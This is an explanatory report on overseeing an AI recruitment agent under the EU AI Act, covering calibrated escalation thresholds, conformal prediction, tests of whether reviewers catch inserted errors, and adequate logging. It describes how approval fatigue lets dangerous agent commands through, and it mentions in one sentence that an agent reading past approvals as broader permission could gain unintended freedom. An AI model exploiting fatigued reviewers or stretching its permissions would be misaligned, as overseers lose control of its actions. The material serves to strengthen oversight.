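A model's confidence often doesn't fall far enough when it meets something new. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five leading models 300 questions about events after their training data ended, and all five were overconfident. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict people's age at death and to give the probability that each guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34%, but the true figure was about 10%.

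Ibrahim and Zaki found a more troubling result with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed labels and reports a probability for each. When classifying empathy in conversations between people supporting one another, Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items and got only 38% of those right. Its confidence was unusually accurate on a dialect task where the researchers had expected trouble. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

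Models recognise some unfamiliar questions more easily than others. *ConfidenceBench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions. The better models were slightly underconfident about facts they could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The dangerous cases are probably those that look ordinary, such as a CV with a familiar job title that means something different in the applicant's country.

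The recruitment agent's provider shouldn't rely on the score to detect these cases. It can instead set fixed rules for escalation, such as sending a recruiter the first 50 invitations for any new type of job and every application in a language the provider has not tested.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a review costs *c*, an error costs *L*, and reviewers catch a share *r* of the errors they see. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the agent is right. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is

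(1 − *p*)*L*

If it escalates, the employer pays for the review and for any error the reviewer misses:

*c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L*

Acting alone is no more expensive than escalating if *r*(1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*, which gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/(*rL*)

At €50 an hour, a recruiter's six-minute review of an interview invitation costs €5 (*c*). Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour for two people, which costs €100 (*L*). If reviewers catch every error (*r* = 1), the agent should act alone only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If they catch half of the errors (*r* = 0.5), the threshold is 90%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − *c*/*L* is the only optimal threshold when reviewers are perfect, and that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected cost.

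The formula assumes that reviewers never cancel a good invitation. If they wrongly cancel a share *f* of good invitations, and each mistake also costs *L*, the threshold becomes (*r* − *c*/*L*)/(*r* + *f*). With *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, the threshold drops from 0.90 to about 0.87.

The agent acts alone more often when reviewers are weaker, because review is less often worth its price. If an invitation is 92% likely to be right, sending it without review has an expected cost of €8. A perfect reviewer reduces that to the €5 price of the review, so escalation is worthwhile. A reviewer who misses half of the errors brings the total to €9 (€5 for the review and €4 of expected loss), so the employer saves money by skipping the review. This doesn't make anyone safer, because 8% of these invitations are now mistakes that a perfect reviewer would have caught.

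At *r* = 0.05, the threshold reaches zero and the agent never escalates. An employer could therefore cut its review work by letting its reviewers get worse. The employer can measure *r* with test cases, and it should treat a low value as a reason to improve the reviews before changing the threshold.

The formula also uses the same *r* for every case, although a reviewer can rescue some cases and not others. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying agents in a simulated household to the same point and trying every option from there. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions, because the score still ranked the cases in the same order.

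Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on whether help had worked. It handed over 35% of 300 new tasks, compared with 48% for a rule based on risk alone, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. The helper was a stronger AI model, so the figures may not apply to human reviewers. The employer can still estimate *r* separately for, say, missing documents and borderline qualifications.

### Harm that should not have a price

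The example uses invitations because a wasted interview has a reasonably clear cost. *L* is much harder to quantify for an applicant the agent rejects because of her age. A court might award her compensation, but the award would not measure the value of equal treatment, and most people discriminated against in hiring never find out.

Even with an agreed figure, the formula has a problem because its threshold depends on what reviews cost. If recruiters' wages doubled, *c* would rise to €10 and the threshold for perfect reviewers would fall from 0.95 to 0.90, so more applicants would face an unreviewed decision because recruiters had become more expensive. Applicants would bear the harm of the employer's saving. The formula also counts each error separately, while discrimination tends to repeat the same error against the same group.

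Every employer limits its spending on reviews and so implicitly sets a price, and the formula can help show what a given budget implies. But this is a poor reason to let the agent reject people alone. Where a decision affects fundamental rights, the employer should first decide which cases a person must see, then use uncertainty to choose which of those cases get more time or a second reviewer.

### Errors over many steps

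Small error rates add up over a run. If an agent takes 20 steps, each has a 99% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

For the whole run to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. If each of the recruitment agent's 12 model calls succeeded 99% of the time, all 12 would succeed in about 89% of applications.

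Real steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their scores can give the wrong answer even if each score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin flip and each succeed half of the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

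In tests of two models on simulated household tasks, failures clustered, and multiplying per-step success rates underestimated the agents' reliability beyond the first few steps. The 82% is therefore a rough guide. The calculation also assumes that an agent can't recover from a failed step, although many agents retry.

The provider can base escalation on a single step or on the whole run. Escalating per step can stop a problem early, but it interrupts people more often. If 2% of the recruitment agent's 24,000 monthly model calls triggered a review, recruiters would get 480 questions a month, and about 22% of applications would stop at least once. A model's doubts during a run may also be a poor predictor of failure. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, and it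 fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

A score for the whole run can draw on everything that has happened. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, trains such a score on features of the complete run. A score is of little use after the agent has sent the email, so the software should calculate it just before any action that is hard to undo. For the recruitment agent, one score before each invitation, plus a few fixed triggers such as an incomplete CV, should be enough.

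### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to obtain a statistical guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are correct. The system returns a set of possible answers, which grows when it is uncertain. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method. For the recruitment agent, with a permitted error rate α of 5%, it would work like this:

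1. Recruiters label 500 applications as "invite" or "don't invite".
2. For each one, the software calculates how badly the model's output fits the correct label, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it.
3. It sorts these 500 scores and takes the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, here the 476th smallest, as the limit.
4. For a new application, it keeps every label whose score is within the limit. If exactly one label remains, the agent can act on it. Otherwise, a recruiter decides.

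The set then contains the correct label at least 95% of the time on average. This holds for any model, however poor, because a poor model produces more sets with both labels.

The guarantee covers all cases together, including those the agent escalates, so the error rate can be higher among the cases it decides alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applications get both labels. Those sets always contain the correct label, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the 400 applications the agent decides alone, an error rate of 12.5%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aims to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. The overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for a small group of applicants.

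All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled cases and the new ones could have come in any order without changing the statistics. Applications from one stable hiring process may come close to meeting it. The assumption fails if the employer opens a new type of job or applicants start writing their CVs with a new tool. It also fails for the steps within a single run, because each step depends on the ones before it. Each case should therefore be a whole application.

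*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) updates the abstention rule as partial feedback arrives, even if someone is trying to mislead the system. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its threshold on separate data and claims no conformal guarantee if conditions change. A recruitment provider that tunes its threshold the same way should be equally careful about promising such a guarantee.

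### Setting and maintaining the threshold

In the following procedure, the results are invented:

1. **Label a sample.** The provider draws 400 of the agent's proposed invitations at random. Two recruiters judge each one separately, without seeing the agent's score, and a third settles disagreements. At six minutes a case, the first two need 80 hours. If they often disagree, the job criteria may be too vague for a precise threshold to mean much.
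2. **Calibrate.** The provider compares stated confidence with the labels. Of 200 invitations with a score of at least 98%, 194 were right (97%). Of 120 with scores from 90% to 97%, 106 were right (88%). Of 80 with lower scores, 56 were right (70%). The software uses these observed shares in place of the stated ones.
3. **Set the threshold.** At 0.95, only the top band passes. Without calibration, an invitation with a stated confidence of 96% would also have gone out, although that band is right only 88% of the time. With 200 cases, the true figure for the top band could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, so a cautious provider would label more before relying on it.
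4. **Check each group of applicants.** The top band might be right 97% of the time overall but only 90% of the time for graduates of well-known universities, who would then take interview places from better applicants. Small groups need extra labelled cases. Separate thresholds by age or sex could themselves be unequal treatment, so it is safer to raise the threshold for everyone or fix the cause. The provider should also check whether some groups wait longer because the agent escalates them more often.
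5. **Limit the queue.** Half of the sample fell below the threshold, which means about 300 escalations and 30 hours of work a month. Added to the 140 hours for rejections, that is more than one recruiter can do. When the queue is full, the software should hold further invitations, as it does with rejections, and not lower the threshold to clear the backlog.
6. **Log the decision.** Each record should contain the original score, the calibrated probability, the threshold, the version of the calibration and the reason for any escalation. The provider should also keep the values of *c*, *L* and *r* behind each threshold.
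7. **Recalibrate after every model change.** The log already shows when the model changes. Until the provider has checked the new version, every invitation can go to a recruiter.

A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate good results from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues used a standard statistical correction to cut the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.01. But the original score ranked a successful solution above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and this kind of correction doesn't change the ranking. The provider should therefore check that higher scores go with better results. If the bands in step 2 had all been about 89% right, no threshold could have separated good invitations from bad ones.

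A new model may be worse calibrated than the one it replaces. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models and worse than the 0.1875 expected from someone who guesses among four options and states a 25% chance of being right. The provider can save recruiters' time by running the new version on applications they have already labelled and asking them to judge only the invitations that the old version would not have sent.

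Software outside the model should compare the score with the threshold, because an ordinary program can do this correctly every time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead let eight models decide whether to act or escalate, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Some preferred to act at an accuracy of about 54%, while others still preferred to escalate at 90%. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning.

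### Confident errors and random audits

A threshold cannot catch an error that has a high confidence score. Even if the calibration is right, about nine of the 300 invitations sent without human review each month (3%) will be mistakes. If the calibration is wrong, there could be many more, and reviewers will not be able to tell from the escalated cases.

Wrong answers often come with high confidence. In Sánchez's study, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Under a revised scoring of the same answers, the share fell to about half. Models from the six companies also tended to fail on the same questions, so checking with a second supplier's model would still have missed some of these errors.

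The remedy is to have recruiters check a random sample of the cases the agent did not escalate. Checking 30 of the recruitment agent's cases a month would take three hours. If the true error rate is 3%, there is a 40% chance that a month's sample contains no errors, so one month without errors is only weak evidence that the agent makes none. If a model update raises the rate to 10%, the chance of finding at least one error is 96%. Small changes can be detected only over longer periods, such as six months, which would provide 180 cases.

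The sample must be random. If recruiters pick out only invitations that look odd, they will miss the errors they need to find, which look normal. A few audit cases can come from each type of job, as long as they are chosen at random within each type and the provider adjusts the totals.

Audits also keep the calibration up to date. Without them, new labels would come only from cases below the threshold, and the provider would have no new evidence about the scores it trusts most. Interviews provide some evidence without extra work, such as when an interviewer finds that an applicant lacks a required licence. They cannot fully replace audits, because an interviewer may reject a suitable applicant for reasons the agent could not have known.

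### Article 14 does not ask for a threshold

None of this is required, since Article 14 never mentions confidence. Having a threshold also does not prove compliance.

A tested threshold can still support several parts of the provider's case. The labelled sample helps show that oversight is proportionate, because it gives a reason for reviewing some invitations and not others. A sudden rise in escalations can alert the employer to an anomaly, such as a broken text extractor. The calibration results also provide the accuracy information for the instructions for use, including what lowers accuracy, such as scanned CVs.

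Recruiters may assume that somebody has checked any invitation that was not escalated. The instructions should state plainly that nobody has, and give the error rate from the latest audits. An auditor should ask for those audit results and the labelled sample as well as the threshold, because a threshold of 0.95 means little if nobody has compared the scores with actual outcomes.

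## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

If a recruiter approves all 1,400 of the recruitment agent's proposed rejections in a month, the log will contain 1,400 valid approvals, whether the recruiter read every CV or none. The employer can test this most directly by inserting some proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the recruiter catches.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

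Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

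Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two programs that decide which of an agent's actions need approval. One sends a reviewer five actions a day and the other sends 500. With the second program, which looks more cautious, a malicious action is more likely to get through, because by the 300th harmless request the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit.

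That example is invented, but Anthropic has measured how people review a real agent's requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Many of those approvals are probably right, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

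Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had less to lose than in their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that treats past approvals as permission for future actions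 could therefore gain freedom that nobody meant to give it.

### Evidence that review often fails

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is an early full statement of the case against relying on human review. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws: people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The resulting false sense of security lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

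Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. A private employer has no such public review, but before relying on its recruiters to catch errors, it could still demand evidence that they do.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that recommended applicants.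 The "generic" systems took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

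The professionals were as likely to follow the generic systems as the fair ones. Those working alone had favoured women. With a fair system this bias disappeared, and with a generic one it became discrimination against women. The fair systems did not remove bias over nationality. People who knew that the system could discriminate still failed to correct it, which is particularly relevant to Article 14.

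Even when the system rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it would do better. Most participants would have earned more by following the advice. But the advice still shifted their choices, so reviewers can disagree with a system often and still fail to remove its bias.

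The experiment was much simpler than real recruitment. The professionals compared six characteristics instead of reading CVs, and nobody's job was at stake. But the interviews and workshops that followed suggest that reviewers might do worse when working for a real employer, because participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

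### Where review has helped

A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides good evidence that human reviewers can correct an algorithm's errors. Its staff decide which reports to investigate, using an algorithm that scores each report for risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

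At the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared four years of staff decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% under the staff's decisions.

The staff knew some of the algorithm's limits and had information it did not use, such as what the caller had said. A recruiter who sees only the agent's summary of a CV has no such advantage. A recruiter who can open the original CV and compare it with the job criteria is in a better position, although neither study shows that recruiters would do as well as the staff did.

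Explanations of an AI system's recommendations can make reviewers more or less likely to catch its errors. The EDPS cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to be right. It also describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. A short, plausible reason for rejecting an applicant could mislead a recruiter in the same way.

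### What data protection authorities ask for

EDPS lists common assumptions about human oversight that often prove false, including that operators know what to do, have the time and authority to do it, and will notice a system's defects. In Poland, employment advisers were formally allowed to change the category that an algorithm assigned to a job seeker, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

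According to the EDPS, effective oversight requires that the operator have a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override and intentions that fit the role. Operators can fail to meet the last condition without acting in bad faith. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

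The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March of that year, turns similar concerns into questions an organisation can ask itself. They cover four areas:

- **Human:** reviewers consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and understand roughly how it reaches its results.
- **Technology and design:** the screen gives enough information without overwhelming reviewers or steering them, for example with a red risk score.
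- **Process:** reviewers have enough time and can disagree without punishment.
- **Governance:** the organisation trains reviewers, tests the process and remains responsible for the outcome.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. The guidance concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a decision may still legally count as automated if a human gives it only a token review. Good answers to these questions would also help an employer argue that it complies with the AI Act, but would not be enough to prove it.

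An auditor could check most of these points from documents. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this checklist approach with experiments. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have been trained on automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation could tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. An experiment tests whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace.

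Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For the recruitment agent, doing both from the start seems better. If the checklist shows that recruiters cannot open the original CV, the employer can fix that before spending anything on a test. Once the basic conditions are in place, only a test can show whether they are enough for recruiters to catch errors.

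### How to run an inserted-error test

The employer could test its recruiters over one month as follows:

1. **Write the errors.** Prepare 60 invented applications that the agent wrongly proposes to reject, based on mistakes that audits or complaints have revealed. Two experienced recruiters who will not take the test must agree on the correct decision in each.
2. **Add correct proposals.** Prepare another 60 invented applications in which the rejection is right. Without them, a recruiter who refused every proposal would get a perfect score.
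3. **Mix them into the queue.** Spread the 120 cases at random over 20 working days, including late afternoons. That is six a day, and at six minutes each they take 12 hours of work a month.
4. **Vary the order.** For a random half of the cases, have the recruiter read the evidence and record a judgement before the agent's proposal appears. For the other half, show the proposal first.
5. **Record the decision, the reason and the time taken.** A recruiter who refuses a proposal for an unrelated reason has not caught the error.
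6. **Give feedback, then repeat.** Show recruiters what they missed, and run the test again every quarter and after any major change to the model, the screen or the team.

The result depends largely on which errors are inserted. If they are all obvious, such as a nurse rejected for having no nursing qualification when the CV lists one on the first page, a high score doesn't show that reviewers would catch subtler errors. The employer should therefore report results by type of error as well as in total.

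For discrimination, there may be no agreed correct decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that provider, deployer and reviewer may interpret fairness differently, which makes it hard to show that automation bias distorted a decision. The employer can partly avoid this problem by showing recruiters, weeks apart, two CVs that differ only in, say, the graduation year. If recruiters approve the rejection of the older applicant more often across many such pairs, they are treating like cases differently, whichever decision was right.

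### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose the recruiters catch 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%. Another 60 errors of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result, so the employer should calculate a range. A standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught (0.75), *n* is the number of errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 63% to 84%. If the employer had decided in advance that recruiters must catch at least 80%, this test could not show whether they do. Four quarterly tests with the same result would give 180 out of 240 and a narrower range of about 69% to 80%.

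The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If one recruiter handles most of them, the result describes that recruiter better than the team.

Results for each type of error are less certain. Suppose there were 15 errors of each of four types, and recruiters caught 14 incomplete CVs, 13 uses of the wrong job criteria, 11 misread foreign qualifications and 7 miscounted career breaks. The catch rate for career breaks is then 47%, with an interval of roughly 25% to 70%. The interval is too wide for a precise estimate, but the low rate is reason enough to look at how the screen presents career breaks.

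If recruiters caught 26 of 30 errors when they judged the evidence first and 19 of 30 when they saw the proposal first, the difference would be 23 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 40 points. The employer should repeat the comparison before drawing a firm conclusion about which order works better.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

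An override rate means little unless the employer also knows how often the agent is wrong. If recruiters overturn 14 of the 1,400 proposed rejections, they may have caught every error, but if the agent made 140 errors, they caught at most a tenth of them.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this agreement may reflect trust but also raises doubts about whether the officers used their own judgement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation.

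The inserted-error test provides what is missing. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *r* the share of errors that recruiters catch, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they wrongly overturn. The override rate is then

*o* = *er* + (1 − *e*)*f*

which gives

*e* = (*o* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

If recruiters overturn 5% of real proposals, and in the test they catch 75% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct proposals, the agent's error rate *e* is about 4.1%. The agent would then make about 58 wrong proposals a month, and recruiters would miss about 14 of them. This is only an estimate, because real errors may be harder to spot than inserted ones, but knowing that there are roughly 14 wrongful rejections a month is far more useful to the employer than knowing the 5% override rate.

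Review times alone don't show whether recruiters catch errors, since a recruiter can spend six minutes on a CV and still miss one. The employer can compare review times for the errors recruiters caught with those for the errors they missed. If recruiters took equally long over both, giving them more time may not help much.

### Testing without harming applicants or staff

The employer should never test a recruiter by inserting an error into a real application. If the recruiter missed it, the applicant would lose a chance at a job.

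The Spanish agency AESIA's guide to human oversight (2025) recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to show whether people rely too much on the system. The mode should work only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. Deployers would use it before release and for training. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice the problem and enter the right one.

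The Dutch draft instead suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers object. The EDPS describes a similar test in airport security, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times during live screening and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

AESIA's approach of using a test environment is safer, but a recruiter there knows it is a test and does not have 70 real cases waiting. For recruitment, a reasonable compromise is to start in the test environment and then add invented applicants to the live queue. The email gateway should block any email about their application numbers, and the log should mark them so they don't distort the rejection rate. For an insulin pump, the test should stay out of live use because one technical fault could injure a patient.

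Recruiters should know that the employer runs such tests, but not when. The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. In Poland, a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change, and they rarely made any because they feared punishment. A recruiter who fears a penalty for missing an inserted error might reject good proposals, which the 60 correct cases would reveal. The employer should use the results first to improve the screen, the workload and the training, and should not discipline anyone over a single test.

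### Comparing the remedies

If recruiters miss too many errors, the employer has several options, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some of it comes from three user studies of how people check an agent's work, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Participants who were given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

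| Remedy | What the evidence shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better chosen prompts | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts | How much accuracy would recover with fewer prompts |
| Evidence before recommendation | EDPS reports that this can reduce automation bias, with radiology as an example | How large the effect is in hiring |
| A clearer screen | Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found errors faster | Better accuracy; participants only became more confident |
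| Workload limits | Excessive workloads contributed to weak oversight in Poland | A safe number of cases per day |
| Authority to refuse | Hotline staff in Allegheny County used it to correct wrong scores | That authority is enough; the professionals in the Commission's experiment had it too |
| Independent second review | EDPS says it helps to detect occasional mistakes | Whether it catches errors that both reviewers are likely to miss |

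Anthropic's data also suggest that people engage more with a meaningful choice. Its users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this doesn't show that they reject the right plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to reviewers. The employer using the recruitment agent can't skip human review of rejected candidates, because the GDPR probably requires a person to make those decisions, but it can remove approval prompts for trivial steps.

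Asking recruiters to judge the evidence before they see the agent's proposal is probably the best change to try next. They have to read the CV anyway, so it should add little time, and the employer also gets a record of decisions that the proposal did not influence. Training can include examples of the agent's past mistakes, since the EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly work without AI, so that they keep the skills to judge its output.

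A second review takes the most time, because reviewing all 1,400 proposals twice would add 140 hours a month. It works best if the second recruiter doesn't know what the first decided. If each catches 75% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.25², or about 94%. But suppose 10 of the 60 inserted errors are impossible to spot because the screen hides part of the CV. Each recruiter then catches 45 of the other 50, and together they would catch about 49.5 of the 60, or 83%. Showing the whole CV would make those ten errors detectable and take much less work than a second review.

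## Judging whether the records are sufficient

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system but sets no test for it. An auditor who finds 60,000 logged events a month still has to decide whether they are enough. At least four views exist on what is enough, ranging from a basic capability to record events to a full account of how people and the agent worked together.

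Suppose a 57-year-old applicant complains, five months after her rejection, that the recruitment agent discriminated against her because of her age. She has eight years of experience, but the text extractor read only part of her CV, and recruiter R-17 approved her rejection. The employer needs to find out what happened, who decided, why, and whether it treated other applicants the same way.

### A capability to record events

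The narrowest reading stays closest to the wording of Article 12, which says the system must "technically allow for" automatic recording of events that serve three purposes. Under this reading, a provider complies if it can link each type of event to one of those purposes. The fixed list of fields for biometric identification supports this reading, because lawmakers could have listed fields for other systems too. *Agentic process evidence* also points out that keeping a log is a separate duty from enabling oversight under Article 14, which suggests that weak oversight doesn't by itself make the logging deficient.

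This reading has a practical advantage. The provider can check its compliance before it sells the agent, without guessing which disputes will arise later.

Its weakness is that a log can serve all three purposes overall without explaining an individual case. The employer might find a warning from the text extractor, a proposal to reject, an approval and an email, but no record of whether the warning concerned the same CV or what R-17 saw before approving.

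### A record from which someone can reconstruct the run

On a stricter reading, "traceability" requires that someone can reconstruct the system's steps in a particular case, since otherwise nobody could trace how it functioned. Surapani and colleagues state that for high-risk agents, reconstructing the chain of authorisation is a legal obligation and not merely good practice. They also say that no regulation mandates their detailed requirements. The two statements are compatible if the law requires the result but leaves the method open. However, they don't identify the words in the Act that require this result.

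*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes software that keeps such a record in an append-only log. Retrying a task does not erase the failed attempt, and replacing a task does not erase the version of the rules under which the original ran. An investigator can therefore see both the current state of the work and its state at any earlier time. If the employer changed its approval rule in March, the record of a February rejection would still include the old rule.

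There is some evidence that lawyers expect this much. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed technical documentation for fictional AI systems. The main weakness they identified under Article 12 was that the systems often did not log their intermediate decision-making steps. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarised the experts' comments, so this is a rough guide to their views. Still, it fits the reconstruction reading better than the narrow one.

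Providers may object that keeping sufficient records costs too much. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a "Fragmented Trace Problem", in which the data about one automated decision are spread over several layers of infrastructure and no single log format captures how the system reached it. Rules prescribe what to record without giving a data model, so each provider has to join the layers itself. For the recruitment agent, most of that work is adding run identifiers, parent fields and version numbers, which costs much less if the provider does it at the start.

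### A record that settles the legal question

A record can be complete in an engineer's eyes and still leave a lawyer's question open. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this into a criterion. Let *D* be a yes-or-no question of fact and *E* the record. The record is adequate for that question only if there is a procedure *f* such that

*f*(*E*) = the true answer to *D*

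in every case the question covers. Put another way, if two different histories would leave the same record but require different answers, nobody can settle the question from that record.

For questions about specific events and how they relate, Janssen argues that the record needs two things. It needs a typing, which assigns each event to the relevant legal category, such as "personal data" or "external recipient". It also needs the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether someone had authority at the time. He demonstrates this with four questions:

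| Question | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Something was sent | The category of the data, and whether the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action took place | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
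| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The agent used it | When it began, its limits, and whether anyone had revoked it |

The information barrier is the clearest example. If one agent reads confidential documents about a planned takeover and another writes to a trading desk, only a record of where the message's content came from can show whether the barrier was breached.

The minimum record is therefore the event log plus legal categories and relations. Janssen argues that neither addition can replace the other. Without categories, an auditor can see that data crossed a boundary but not that the law protected the data. Without relations, the auditor can see two correctly labelled events but can't connect them. Signing and hash-chaining the log doesn't supply either one, because the chain protects the entries without adding to them. This counts against the claim in Help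 Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a signing tool, that any implementation with external keys and verifiable chains will satisfy what Article 12 is aiming at.

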